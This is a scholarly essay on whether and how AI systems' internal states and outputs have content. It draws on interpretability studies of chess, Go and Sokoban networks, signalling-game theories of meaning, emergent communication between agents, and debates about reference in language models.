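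So the argument works against claims that rest on a probe's score alone, but it does not show that behaviour must come first. Harding's second condition already requires evidence about what the system does, and every successful intervention on Othello-GPT is also a behavioural result. Behaviour alone may not distinguish belief from acceptance, since a model that wrote the higher cost in every plan might be doing either. The builder's case suggests looking for a second internal state that stays at £9,000.

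Friedman and Duede report a more radical argument by Cappelen and Dever, who hold that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a module outside the brain's circuits that constrains what the brain does. Someone who studied only how neurons fire would never discover the module, even though any explanation of how the brain works would have to include it. A neural network's weights and input determine its activations and output probabilities, so the example is less persuasive for a network on its own than for an agent whose memory, tools or search procedure lie outside the network, as KataGo's search does.

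Behaviour also helps with the first step, choosing which property to look for. Friedman and Duede describe research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Experimenters had been applying signals to the whole fish, and realised that prey produces a much narrower signal only after observing how the fish hunted. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a researcher who trained a probe for living groups in KataGo on positions from ordinary games could get an excellent score whether the network had the concept or only a local method of counting liberties. To find out which, she would need to include positions with large rings, and she knows to include them because KataGo kept losing games in which they appeared.

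## Evidence of simulated play inside a network

The Economic AI is supposed to play some of its games internally, so part of the content of its outputs would come from moves that nobody outside the system sees. A system simulates a game if it has states for moves that no one has made, including the other side's replies, and if the outcome of the imagined game affects what the system does next. Some programs do this because programmers wrote them to. Showing that a trained network has learned to do it without instructions is much harder.

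### Imagined moves that a program can list

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, with the same combination of network and tree search. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), it plays the move that gets the most visits in the search. If 560 of 800 visits go to lines that begin with a sacrifice, 160 to lines that begin with a retreat and 80 to everything else, Leela plays the sacrifice. Anyone can print out the positions it tried.

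Each of those positions is a record in the computer's memory. The program applies the rules of chess to the record just as it would to the real board, so the record is used as a position as well as labelled as one. The record can also be wrong. If a programmer had made a mistake in the rule for castling, some records would show positions that could not result from the moves leading to them. There is little reason to doubt that such a record represents the position that would follow certain moves.

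The visit counts also serve as training data. In the example, training would push the network towards giving the sacrifice a probability of 0.7, the retreat 0.2 and the other moves 0.1 between them. The network thus learns to predict, in a single pass, what result a search would give. It might do so by working through some of the moves itself, or by recognising patterns that usually go with the right answer.

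### The square of a future move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with its search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because their answers were less likely to be obvious. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves.

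For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered board on which Leela preferred a different move, although the alteration hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. The largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to take 50 per cent down to 37. This comparison left out the square of the first move and the altered square, which matter for obvious reasons.

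Information passes between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In the example, the "rook heads" could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking this kind of information lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe also predicted the square where the third move would land, with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

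These results support the claim that some of Leela's states represent a future move. If the activations for h4 meant only that h4 was an important square, it would be hard to explain why the heads for the piece that would land there mattered so much more than the others. But the claim applies to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network solved, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before they filtered the puzzles, the figure was 47 per cent. The effects were weaker in puzzles without such a reply.

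### Replies and rival lines

A simulated game also needs an opponent, and the evidence for one is weaker. Altering the square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and found effects there too, though the seventh seemed close to the network's limit. The opponent's replies at the second and fourth moves still had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves, although probes could read those replies from the activations.

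Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time. Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good continuations a probability of about one half. Altering the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is expected if the network chose a first move partly because of what it led to. Comparing two lines is still far from having a complete strategy in the game theorist's sense.

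Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The same attention head seems to connect move one to move three, three to five, and five to seven when the squares are related in the same way, which suggests a reusable method. But the effects varied greatly with how the squares were related and whether the line ended in checkmate. A network might instead have learned the knight sacrifice, the capture and the rook move as a single complicated pattern. Cruz proposes testing networks on slightly changed rules of chess, where matching familiar patterns would sometimes give the wrong answer.

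Training on the results of a search does not guarantee that a network will search. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play noughts and crosses, rewarding moves that an exhaustive search had found best. The models improved a great deal, but they chose the corresponding move on a rotated or reflected board only about 57 per cent of the time. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a position can have several equally good moves, but a player working through the possible continuations should have been more consistent.

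The pattern explanation threatens the claim that Leela simulates a game more than the claim that it has states for future moves. A network that relies on a learned pattern still needs some record of where the rook will go, but Leela could have used that record without working through the moves one by one.

### Attack and defence on the present board

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer Leela network. "Grandmaster-level" is a generous label. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" for the same network because such ratings come from fast online games or from games against other programs, and the two kinds of rating can differ by hundreds of points.

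Lin and colleagues approximated each layer with a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once, and tried to describe each one in chess terms. One component seemed to mark squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. When they checked it against a written rule, 99.3 per cent of its activations fitted the rule, but it was active on only 23.8 per cent of the squares the rule covered.

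In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a different capture, at 35.8 per cent. The researchers copied the rook component's activation from g7, which a black rook defended, to h7, which it did not. The probability of the queen move dropped to 9.3 per cent, as expected if the network now treated h7 as defended. They also removed the activation of a component that marked White's own pawn on g2, and the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. Taking the pawn off the board similarly raised it to 91.7 per cent.

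This is good evidence for contents about the present board, such as *a rook defends this square* or *my pawn is here*, and for their influence on the next move. It is not evidence of a simulated game, because seeing a checkmate in one requires imagining at most one move, and the network's first choice was a different move. In another position, Lin and colleagues did find look-ahead like that reported by Jenner and colleagues, but this is a single example.

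They also compared the 100 most influential components for each of the network's top two moves. The overlap averaged 7.05 per cent of the combined set, or about 13 shared components. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63 per cent, or about three components. The network therefore uses largely separate components to assess its candidate moves. It could do this by simulating where each move leads or by checking the current board for signs that each move is promising.

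### A plan on a grid

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes between walls onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next. The network had learned the game from rewards alone, with no search procedure and no model of the rules.

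The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one value for every square of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues found many channels that correspond to a direction. In a channel for "right", a high value on a square means that a box on that square will later move right. They classed 59 channels as holding parts of a path and the other 37 as doing something else. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

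Changing the box channels to indicate a different direction made the player take the corresponding action in 86.3 per cent of trials. Changing the channels for the player's own path worked in only 53.2 per cent, but the experiment included moves where the player was pushing a box, when these channels do not matter. Interventions using earlier probes for the player's path had worked in 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes also picked up channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

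The weights show that the network builds a path by marking a few squares next to the boxes and the targets, then extending these fragments step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a fragment and erase it, so that another route can replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

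Taufeeque and colleagues could also use this knowledge to predict how to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, and long paths tended to fade before they were complete. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network could solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks that they had trained separately.

This is the strongest evidence here that a state represents a plan. The network combines states for single pushes into a route, revises the route when the route meets a wall, and then follows it. Taufeeque and colleagues see some truth in the objection that these states estimate reward rather than form part of a plan, so that a high value means *it is good to push right from here*, because the values spread and compete much as estimates of reward would. But the game deducts 0.1 points for each step, so estimates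 of reward should be lower for a long route than for a short one, and these values are not. The network tends to take the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

The channels don't show what attitude the network has to the content. Erasing a route could be described as abandoning an intention or as correcting a false prediction. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the network never has to represent anyone's reply. Its plan is evidence that a network can develop internal processing of future moves without search, but playing a game internally would require more than this.

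### Silent thoughts that carry no position

A language model can also work on a move before it writes anything. In a method called latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations at a given point back in as its next input instead of turning them into a word. People often compare these silent "thoughts" to a scratchpad on which the model could explore several possibilities.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested this idea on a chess-playing language model with 14 billion weights. The model first learned to write explanations of its moves. Further training replaced part of each explanation with four silent thoughts. Reinforcement learning then raised the proportion of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent. To test whether the thoughts contributed to this increase, Kshirsagar replaced them in several ways on the same 100 positions, before and after the reinforcement learning.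 In this run, 58 per cent of the model's moves were legal when its thoughts were left intact.

| In place of the four thoughts | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random numbers of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding to keep the length the same | 39% | 53% |
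| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with the average thought made no difference to the number of legal moves. This is a fairer test than replacing them with zeros, because the average thought looks like a normal input and contains nothing about the board in question. The model was not trained on inputs of zeros, so it might have failed on them even if the thoughts were not vital. The thoughts were also about 0.99 similar from one board to another, on a scale where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The replacements are better evidence than this similarity, because there could still be small but important differences between the thoughts.

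Here the state barely helps to choose the next move. In a larger test on 1,000 positions, removing the silent thoughts altogether made play slightly worse, but nothing suggests that they stand for a move or a position. The result comes from a single training run of a very weak player, which found the best move 9 or 10 per cent of the time, about as often as random legal moves would. It may not hold for other systems. Kshirsagar reports that in Switch, a system trained on mathematics, replacing the thoughts with random numbers lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points.

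### When the look-ahead and the move disagree

In the Leela experiments so far, the network's simulated line and its chosen move mostly agreed, because Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles that it solved. Sandmann and colleagues studied failures. They skipped the later layers and fed the activations from earlier ones directly into the part of the network that chooses moves, which showed what it would have played at each stage. In many puzzles the right move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate.

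Signs of look-ahead were still present in puzzles the network failed to solve. The square of the third move mattered more than other squares, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one puzzle the network assigned the right move a probability of only 5.8 per cent, and cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first's reduced this to 1.0 per cent. So the look-ahead was raising the probability of the right move, but something else outweighed it.

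Sandmann and colleagues think a preference for safety explains the forgotten puzzles. The right move was part of a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and in 68.3 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. When they altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

This does not quite prove that the alteration recovered an answer the network had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the altered network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. The right move in a puzzle is usually aggressive, so any change that makes a network more aggressive will help it solve more puzzles. Random alterations had much less effect, which supports the link with safety, but some of the recovered answers may not have involved look-ahead.

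The network still failed by its own training standard. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, training would have corrected the network. The final probabilities were therefore mistaken on a theory that ties content to training, as was KataGo's confidence in its doomed rings, and the mistake arose without an experimenter editing the network's activations.

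The last layer does make the network stronger overall, however. In a tournament, the full network had a rating of 2268, while a version that took its moves from the layer before had 1670. By the usual formula for such ratings, the full network would take about 97 per cent of the points in games between them. Similarly, when Miłosz and colleagues retrained BT4 on puzzles alone, it got better at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in ordinary play. Reluctance to sacrifice is good policy in most games, but the puzzles are made up of positions where it is a mistake.

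### Mechanism or behaviour

Leela played a different move, so someone who assigned content from behaviour alone would say that it did not see the checkmate, while someone who relied on the mechanism alone might say that it saw the checkmate and rejected it. Sandmann and colleagues lean towards the second description when they say that a model can solve a problem internally and still output the wrong answer.

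In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela predicted a better result for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose. This seems to be weaker evidence than it first appears, because the researchers obtained these predictions by giving the network each resulting position as a new input. The comparison shows that the network could recognise the better position once it was on the board, but not that it had recognised it in advance.

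Both descriptions can be correct if we assign content to particular states. The final probabilities favor a quiet move, and they are wrong. The activations for the third move's square are about the winning line, and they play the same role here as in the solved puzzles where researchers first identified them. A single disagreement with the output is no reason to assign them different content, just as a chess player's thought that a sacrifice wins is still about that sacrifice if she loses her nerve and doesn't play it.

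The disagreements also help to decide what that content is. In a solved puzzle, the state for the rook's square could mean *I will move my rook to h4* or *if I sacrifice the knight, the rook wins on h4*. Both are correct, so solved puzzles cannot show which reading is better. In a forgotten puzzle, the network does not sacrifice the knight, so the state would be false on the first reading. Yet the state is still present, still favours the sacrifice, and accurately reflects what the sacrifice would lead to. The conditional reading fits this better. Simulated play also requires conditional content, because the player will never make most of the moves in an imagined game.

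There may be no exact answer to whether Leela as a whole "saw" the checkmate. The full program solves these puzzles with enough search, so it is more plausible that the program saw the checkmate than that a single pass through the network did. The single pass did not see it under any theory that requires a belief to guide the system's choice.

The Economic AI would face the same problem. Cappelen and Dever suppose that its internal games link each output to a distribution over strategies. But if later processing could override the games, an output might recommend a different distribution from the one the games favoured. The games would then give the content of an internal state, not of the output. To support the link, an experimenter would have to change how a simulated agent replies and check that the output changes to match, including when the AI strongly tends to recommend something else.

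## Evidence from how other systems respond

Cappelen and Dever also appeal to the way stock indices react to the Economic AI's outputs. People usually react to a message because of what it already means, so their reaction can't be what gives it that meaning. But some signals mean nothing until somebody responds to them. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) discusses the example of vervet monkeys, which make a particular sound when they see a snake and run for the trees when they hear it. No monkey defined the sound, so if it means *snake*, this must have something to do with when some monkeys make it and what others do when they hear it.

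### Lewis's signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of such a case in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. In the basic game, each state has one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives an example with three states. The sender uses signal 3 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and signal 1 for state 3. The receiver responds to signal 3 with act 1, to signal 2 with act 2 and to signal 1 with act 3, so the act is always right. The players would do equally well if they both swapped the uses of signals 1 and 3, which is why Skyrms calls the meanings purely conventional. But neither player could swap them alone without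 doing worse. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing alone, and Lewis called the perfect equilibria of this game signalling systems.

Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally. Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution and simple kinds of learning, so the model also covers monkeys, bacteria and neural networks. These processes don't always lead to a signalling system. For example, if state 3 is the most probable, the sender might always send signal 1 and the receiver might always choose act 3. The receiver then has no reason to pay attention to the signal, and the sender has no reason to vary it.

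### A worked example

The toy economy described earlier recorded what followed signal A but not what led the system to emit it. Suppose that the demand for loans is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and that the system emits A with probability 0.9 when demand is strong and 0.2 when it is weak. The overall probability of A is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

A receiver who sees A should then update to

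P(strong | A) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82 and P(weak | A) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

Skyrms measures a signal's informational content by comparing these probabilities with the ones before the signal, using the formula log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)] for each state:

strong: log₂ (0.818 / 0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits

weak: log₂ (0.182 / 0.5) ≈ −1.46 bits.

The content of A is the whole list, ⟨0.71, −1.46⟩. The negative figure is larger in magnitude because A multiplies the probability of strong demand by 1.64 but divides that of weak demand by 2.75. Weighted by the updated probabilities, the two figures average about 0.32 bits, roughly a third of the information needed to determine whether demand is strong or weak. If the system emitted A only when demand was strong, the list would be ⟨1, −∞⟩.

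Suppose the system emits A when demand is weak. On this measure it has made no mistake, since the content of A allowed for an 18 per cent chance of weak demand. *Propositional content in signalling systems* argues that Skyrms's account, like earlier ones based on information, has trouble with misrepresentation. It proposes that a signal's content is the information the signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different states get different signals. For A, this is presumably the equilibrium in which A occurs only when demand is strong. A would then mean that demand is strong, and 18 per cent of its uses would be false.

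### What the receiver needs

Skyrms's list depends only on how probable the states are and what the sender does. Shea and colleagues point out that the list would stay the same even if the receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act. They therefore define a second kind of content, functional content, which depends on the states that help keep the sender and receiver following their rules.

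The calculation starts from the average payoff each side would get if the receiver did its best without signals. A state counts only if both sides do better than this when the signal occurs in that state. The state's weight is the improvement multiplied by the state's probability given the signal, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose banks lend after signal A and hold otherwise, and the system and the banks both get 1 when the banks lend while demand is strong or hold while it is weak, and 0 otherwise. Without signals they would average 0.5. After A, they do better than that only when demand is strong, so strong demand gets all the weight. The functional content of A is therefore *demand is strong*, and an A sent when demand is weak is false. The definition applies only at an equilibrium, so we have to assume that the system's mistakes come from noisy data and that neither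 side could do better by changing its rule.

The two kinds of content can differ greatly. Suppose that 30 per cent of a monkey's alarm calls occur when there is a snake, 20 per cent when there are wild dogs and 50 per cent when there is no danger. Running for the trees improves the monkeys' payoff by 10 when there is a snake and by 3 when there are dogs, and otherwise wastes energy. The weights are 0.3 × 10 = 3 for snakes and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for dogs, or 83 and 17 per cent of the total. "No danger" is the most likely state when the call occurs, but it is not part of the functional content.

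This is close to Millikan's view that content depends on what the signal's consumers need. Running up a tree has helped monkeys when there was a snake, so the call means *snake* even if most calls are false alarms. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes Millikan's example of the honeybee's dance. Features of the dance correspond to facts about the nectar, and this is why the dance gets other bees to respond to the nectar appropriately. A dance that sends them to an empty field still has the function that earlier dances performed. An experimenter who accepts this view has to find out what the receiver does with a signal, under which conditions that response succeeds, and whether those successes explain why the signal continues to be used.

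### Signals that change nothing

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that an artificial agent's messages can match its behaviour without communicating anything. Researchers who train agents to invent their own signals have often counted higher rewards, or messages that match the sender's situation, as evidence of communication. In the study, two neural networks played a simple game with partly conflicting interests. In each round they saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose their actions. After training, an agent's message gave information about the action it was about to take. In the smallest games, where each agent had two possible actions, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202.

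Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing each message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The information that the original messages carried about the sender's action still measured 0.198. The receiver cannot have caused this link, which arose because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message. When separate networks produced them, the measure fell to 0.028.

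In the ordinary version, receivers did get the messages but hardly used them. When Lowe and colleagues changed the message and kept everything else in the round fixed, the change had practically no effect on the receiver's action in 89.3 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest. The receiver could already predict the other agent's action from the payoff table about as well as from the message.

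So these messages have informational content, at least about the sender's acts, but little or no functional content. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, adopts this distinction and warns that a receiver may ignore a signal no matter how informative it is.

Averages can also hide a receiver's reliance on a message. Suppose that one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoff table, so over many random tables each reply follows the announcement "I will do 1" equally often. The averages would show no connection, although the receiver relied on the message every time. Similarly, if traders respond to an output by buying in some circumstances and selling in others, a stock index might show no typical reaction to the output even though all of them use it.

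### Success with pictures of nothing

Receivers may use a signal successfully without using it as the experimenters intended. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeats a game from earlier work in which a sender and a receiver see two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs from the sender's, but of the same two kinds of thing, which should encourage a symbol for *beaver* instead of one for some patch of brown.

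Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the trained agents on random noise as well as photographs. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise images contain no recognisable objects, so the agents must be able to communicate about something else. Their internal states correlated closely with each other (0.98 in the easier game) but only weakly with the image descriptions they had received as input (0.33). The sender represented two similar pictures of avocados very differently, but represented a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically. When the experimenters kept the same pair of noise images but swapped which one was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. A symbol therefore seems to express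 a comparison, something like *the one with more of this property*, rather than a description of one picture.

The noise result doesn't rule out that the agents have concepts, since a person who knows what a beaver is could also find a way to communicate about patterns of static. Agents trained on different photographs chose correctly 83 per cent of the time although they saw different beavers, so their symbols must have depended on something that pictures of the same kind of thing tend to share, though it could be a property that no person would think of as a category. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes the original result as unsurprising, since agents can succeed by turning low-level details of an image into a code, and looks for changes to the game that would encourage more meaningful signals.

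### Translating by belief

If two agents have a working code, one might try to translate it. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, did this for networks that exchange lists of numbers, using the principle that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They measured the difference between beliefs with

D = Σ P(state | message) × ln [P(state | message) / P(state | translation)],

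averaged over the contexts in which the message is likely to occur. The best translation is the one with the smallest D.

Suppose that when English speakers say "demand is probably strong", a listener should give strong demand a probability of 0.8, and when they say "demand is certainly strong", a probability of 0.99. Signal A leads to a probability of 0.82. D is then about 0.001 for the cautious phrase and 0.37 for the confident one, so the cautious phrase is the better translation. Andreas and colleagues proved that a rational listener who relies on a translation loses at most √(2D) of a reward that ranges from 0 to 1, which is about 0.05 for the cautious phrase.

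They also considered translating by what the listener does, but decided against it, and they give a small example to explain why. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, including "hexagon". The other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. "Many" gives the more accurate belief about a hexagon, but in this example only "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever, so a translator who cared only about the reaction would have to translate "hexagon" as "few".

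This matters for the Economic AI because an index records only reactions. Someone who matched its outputs to English sentences by their effect on share prices could end up with translations that are all like giving "few" for "hexagon". Translating by belief also requires knowing the conditions in which the system produces each output.

The method worked well for naming colours and less well for a game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to avoid a collision. In the game, a simulated human listener identified the speaker's situation from a translated machine message 57 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for messages from people and 50 per cent for guessing. This may be partly because the method can only choose among phrases that people used while playing. It would still translate a message with alien content as the nearest human phrase, and only a large D would indicate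 how poor the match was.

### Codes between language models

Newer experiments use language models, which can learn a code during the game without further training. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds with eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each round, both saw the same four objects, and the sender had to indicate one of them to the receiver with a short string of letters that had no agreed meaning. When each agent could see only the last 20 rounds, the receiver was right 66 per cent of the time by the end, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With a private notebook and a suitable number of possible messages, accuracy reached about 87 per cent.

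The agents without a notebook had 27 messages for eight objects, yet 75 per cent of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The agents still did fairly well because the receiver could often rule out the other object, which was not among the four on display. A message that, taken alone, means *small red circle or large blue square* can therefore lead to the right choice. Someone who recorded only the choices would attribute more precise content to the message than it has.

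*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text may invent words when they have to be brief. One attraction of such games, it notes, is that researchers can measure success without being able to interpret the messages. But success can conceal a disagreement about what the messages mean, as Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found with much simpler learners. Two agents took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or a green state, and the receiver, in a separate environment, opened or closed a switch. Neither knew which act was right for which state, and they shared only the signal and the reward. After 10,000 rounds they always succeeded. In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs they used the signals in the same way, but in another 40 per cent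 they used them in opposite ways, as in this example, where opening is right for red and closing for green:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees red | sends x | sends y |
| Sees green | sends y | sends x |
| Receives x | closes | opens |
| Receives y | opens | closes |

Every round ends well. But if Agent 1 assumes that its partner uses x the same way it does, it will wrongly conclude from its rewards that closing is right for red.

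When Agent 1 sends x, Agent 2 reliably performs the right act for red, and when Agent 2 sends x, Agent 1 reliably performs the right act for green. On a consumer-based view, the pair has two one-way codes that use the same signals, so "misunderstanding" may be too strong a word for this. The codes cause problems when a third agent joins and hears x from both without keeping track of who sent it. After another 10,000 rounds, the enlarged groups averaged only 80 per cent of the maximum reward. Groups in which three agents had all played with one another from the beginning nearly always developed a single code, which a fourth agent could learn.

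This is a reason to value the Economic AI's games with other systems, provided that there are several such systems and they also play with one another. It is also a reason not to rely on copies of one system. According to *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), the earliest experiment of this kind with unaltered language models used the same model as sender and receiver. When sender and receiver share all their training, they may agree on a code because it comes naturally to both, and a system with different training might interpret it differently.

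### A bank, a market and a community

A bank that acts on credit scores is a receiver too, but its decisions need not affect how the scores are produced. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors. If the bank started using the scores to decide who gets a Christmas card, SmartCredit would still produce the same scores. On the functional account, the bank's use of the scores helps to fix their content only if the results of that use affect whether or how the system keeps producing them, for instance because the developers retrain it on the bank's bad loans or because banks stop buying scores that lose them money. Then the connection between low scores and unpaid loans helps to explain why the system still produces low scores and why banks still refuse people who have them.

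A market is less like the receiver in Lewis's game, because an index doesn't choose an act and the traders behind it often gain at one another's expense. Signals can survive some conflict of interest, which is why Shea and colleagues require that a state benefit both sides before it counts toward a signal's content. To show that index reactions play the receiver's part for the Economic AI, we would need to know who gains from reacting to an output, in what conditions, and whether those gains keep the system producing it in those conditions. Cappelen and Dever's short description doesn't include this information.

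A speech community fixes a word's meaning without having to react to each use of it. A name can refer to something through a chain of earlier uses, and if joining that chain is enough, a machine might be able to use the name to refer too.

### Inherited reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models' words may refer because the strings the models receive have histories of use. They were replying to the sceptical objection that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that nobody can get from the shape of a word to the thing it stands for. In their main example, Luke reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats it in a text message. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. He has still said something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the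 same words in sand would have said nothing. If a history of use is what separates Luke from the ants, then a model trained on people's sentences seems to be more like Luke.

Grindrod develops the case with Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished a name's producers, who can recognise what it names and add information about it, from its consumers, who rely on that information. (Millikan uses "consumer" in a different sense.) Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. They store information associated with each name, and they depend on people to keep the names connected to the world.

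Evans also required an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, which helped to explain which meaning an ambiguous word has on a given occasion. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, including how the conversation continues, can settle the meaning instead. If a model writes "the bank was closed" and the discussion turns to savings, "bank" would refer to a financial institution partly because of the replies.

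Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history alone cannot explain reference. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on Hilary Putnam's story of a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. "Water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, apparently because the word's history involves a different liquid on each planet. Ostertag replies that a good explanation has to cite a difference between what happened and the alternative being considered. History explains why our word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ here, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present wherever water was.

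Speakers may defer to chemists about what "water" refers to, but chemists do not use the word only for pure samples of H₂O. They also ask for a glass of water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water depends on the experiment. Speakers would therefore have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they do this without mentioning what they believe or intend. Kripke himself required each speaker to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person from whom the speaker heard it. Ostertag accepts that models' words refer if models have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference, but doubts that either is true.

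The oxygen problem is serious for a theory of how "water" got its reference, but it may not affect a model that learns the word later. By then, English speakers have somehow settled that "water" refers to water and not oxygen. Luke only has to take over that reference, so Ostertag's better argument is the one from Kripke's intention. Grindrod's use of Millikan offers a reply. On Millikan's theory, a word keeps its function when people reproduce it because of what it has done for speakers and hearers. A model trained to predict words becomes sensitive to people's reasons for using them, so the words' function helps to explain why the model produces them, whereas it plays no part in explaining what the ants produce. This seems enough for names such as "Peano", though it makes reference depend on how the model learned and not just on where its words came from.

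The argument has a limited range in any case. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that the argument's examples are all names and words for natural kinds. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and "democracy" doesn't obviously trace back to any object. An invented signal has no history of human use. If the Economic AI printed "lend", the output might inherit the word's ordinary meaning, but the content Cappelen and Dever propose, a distribution over sets of strategies, would need some other source.

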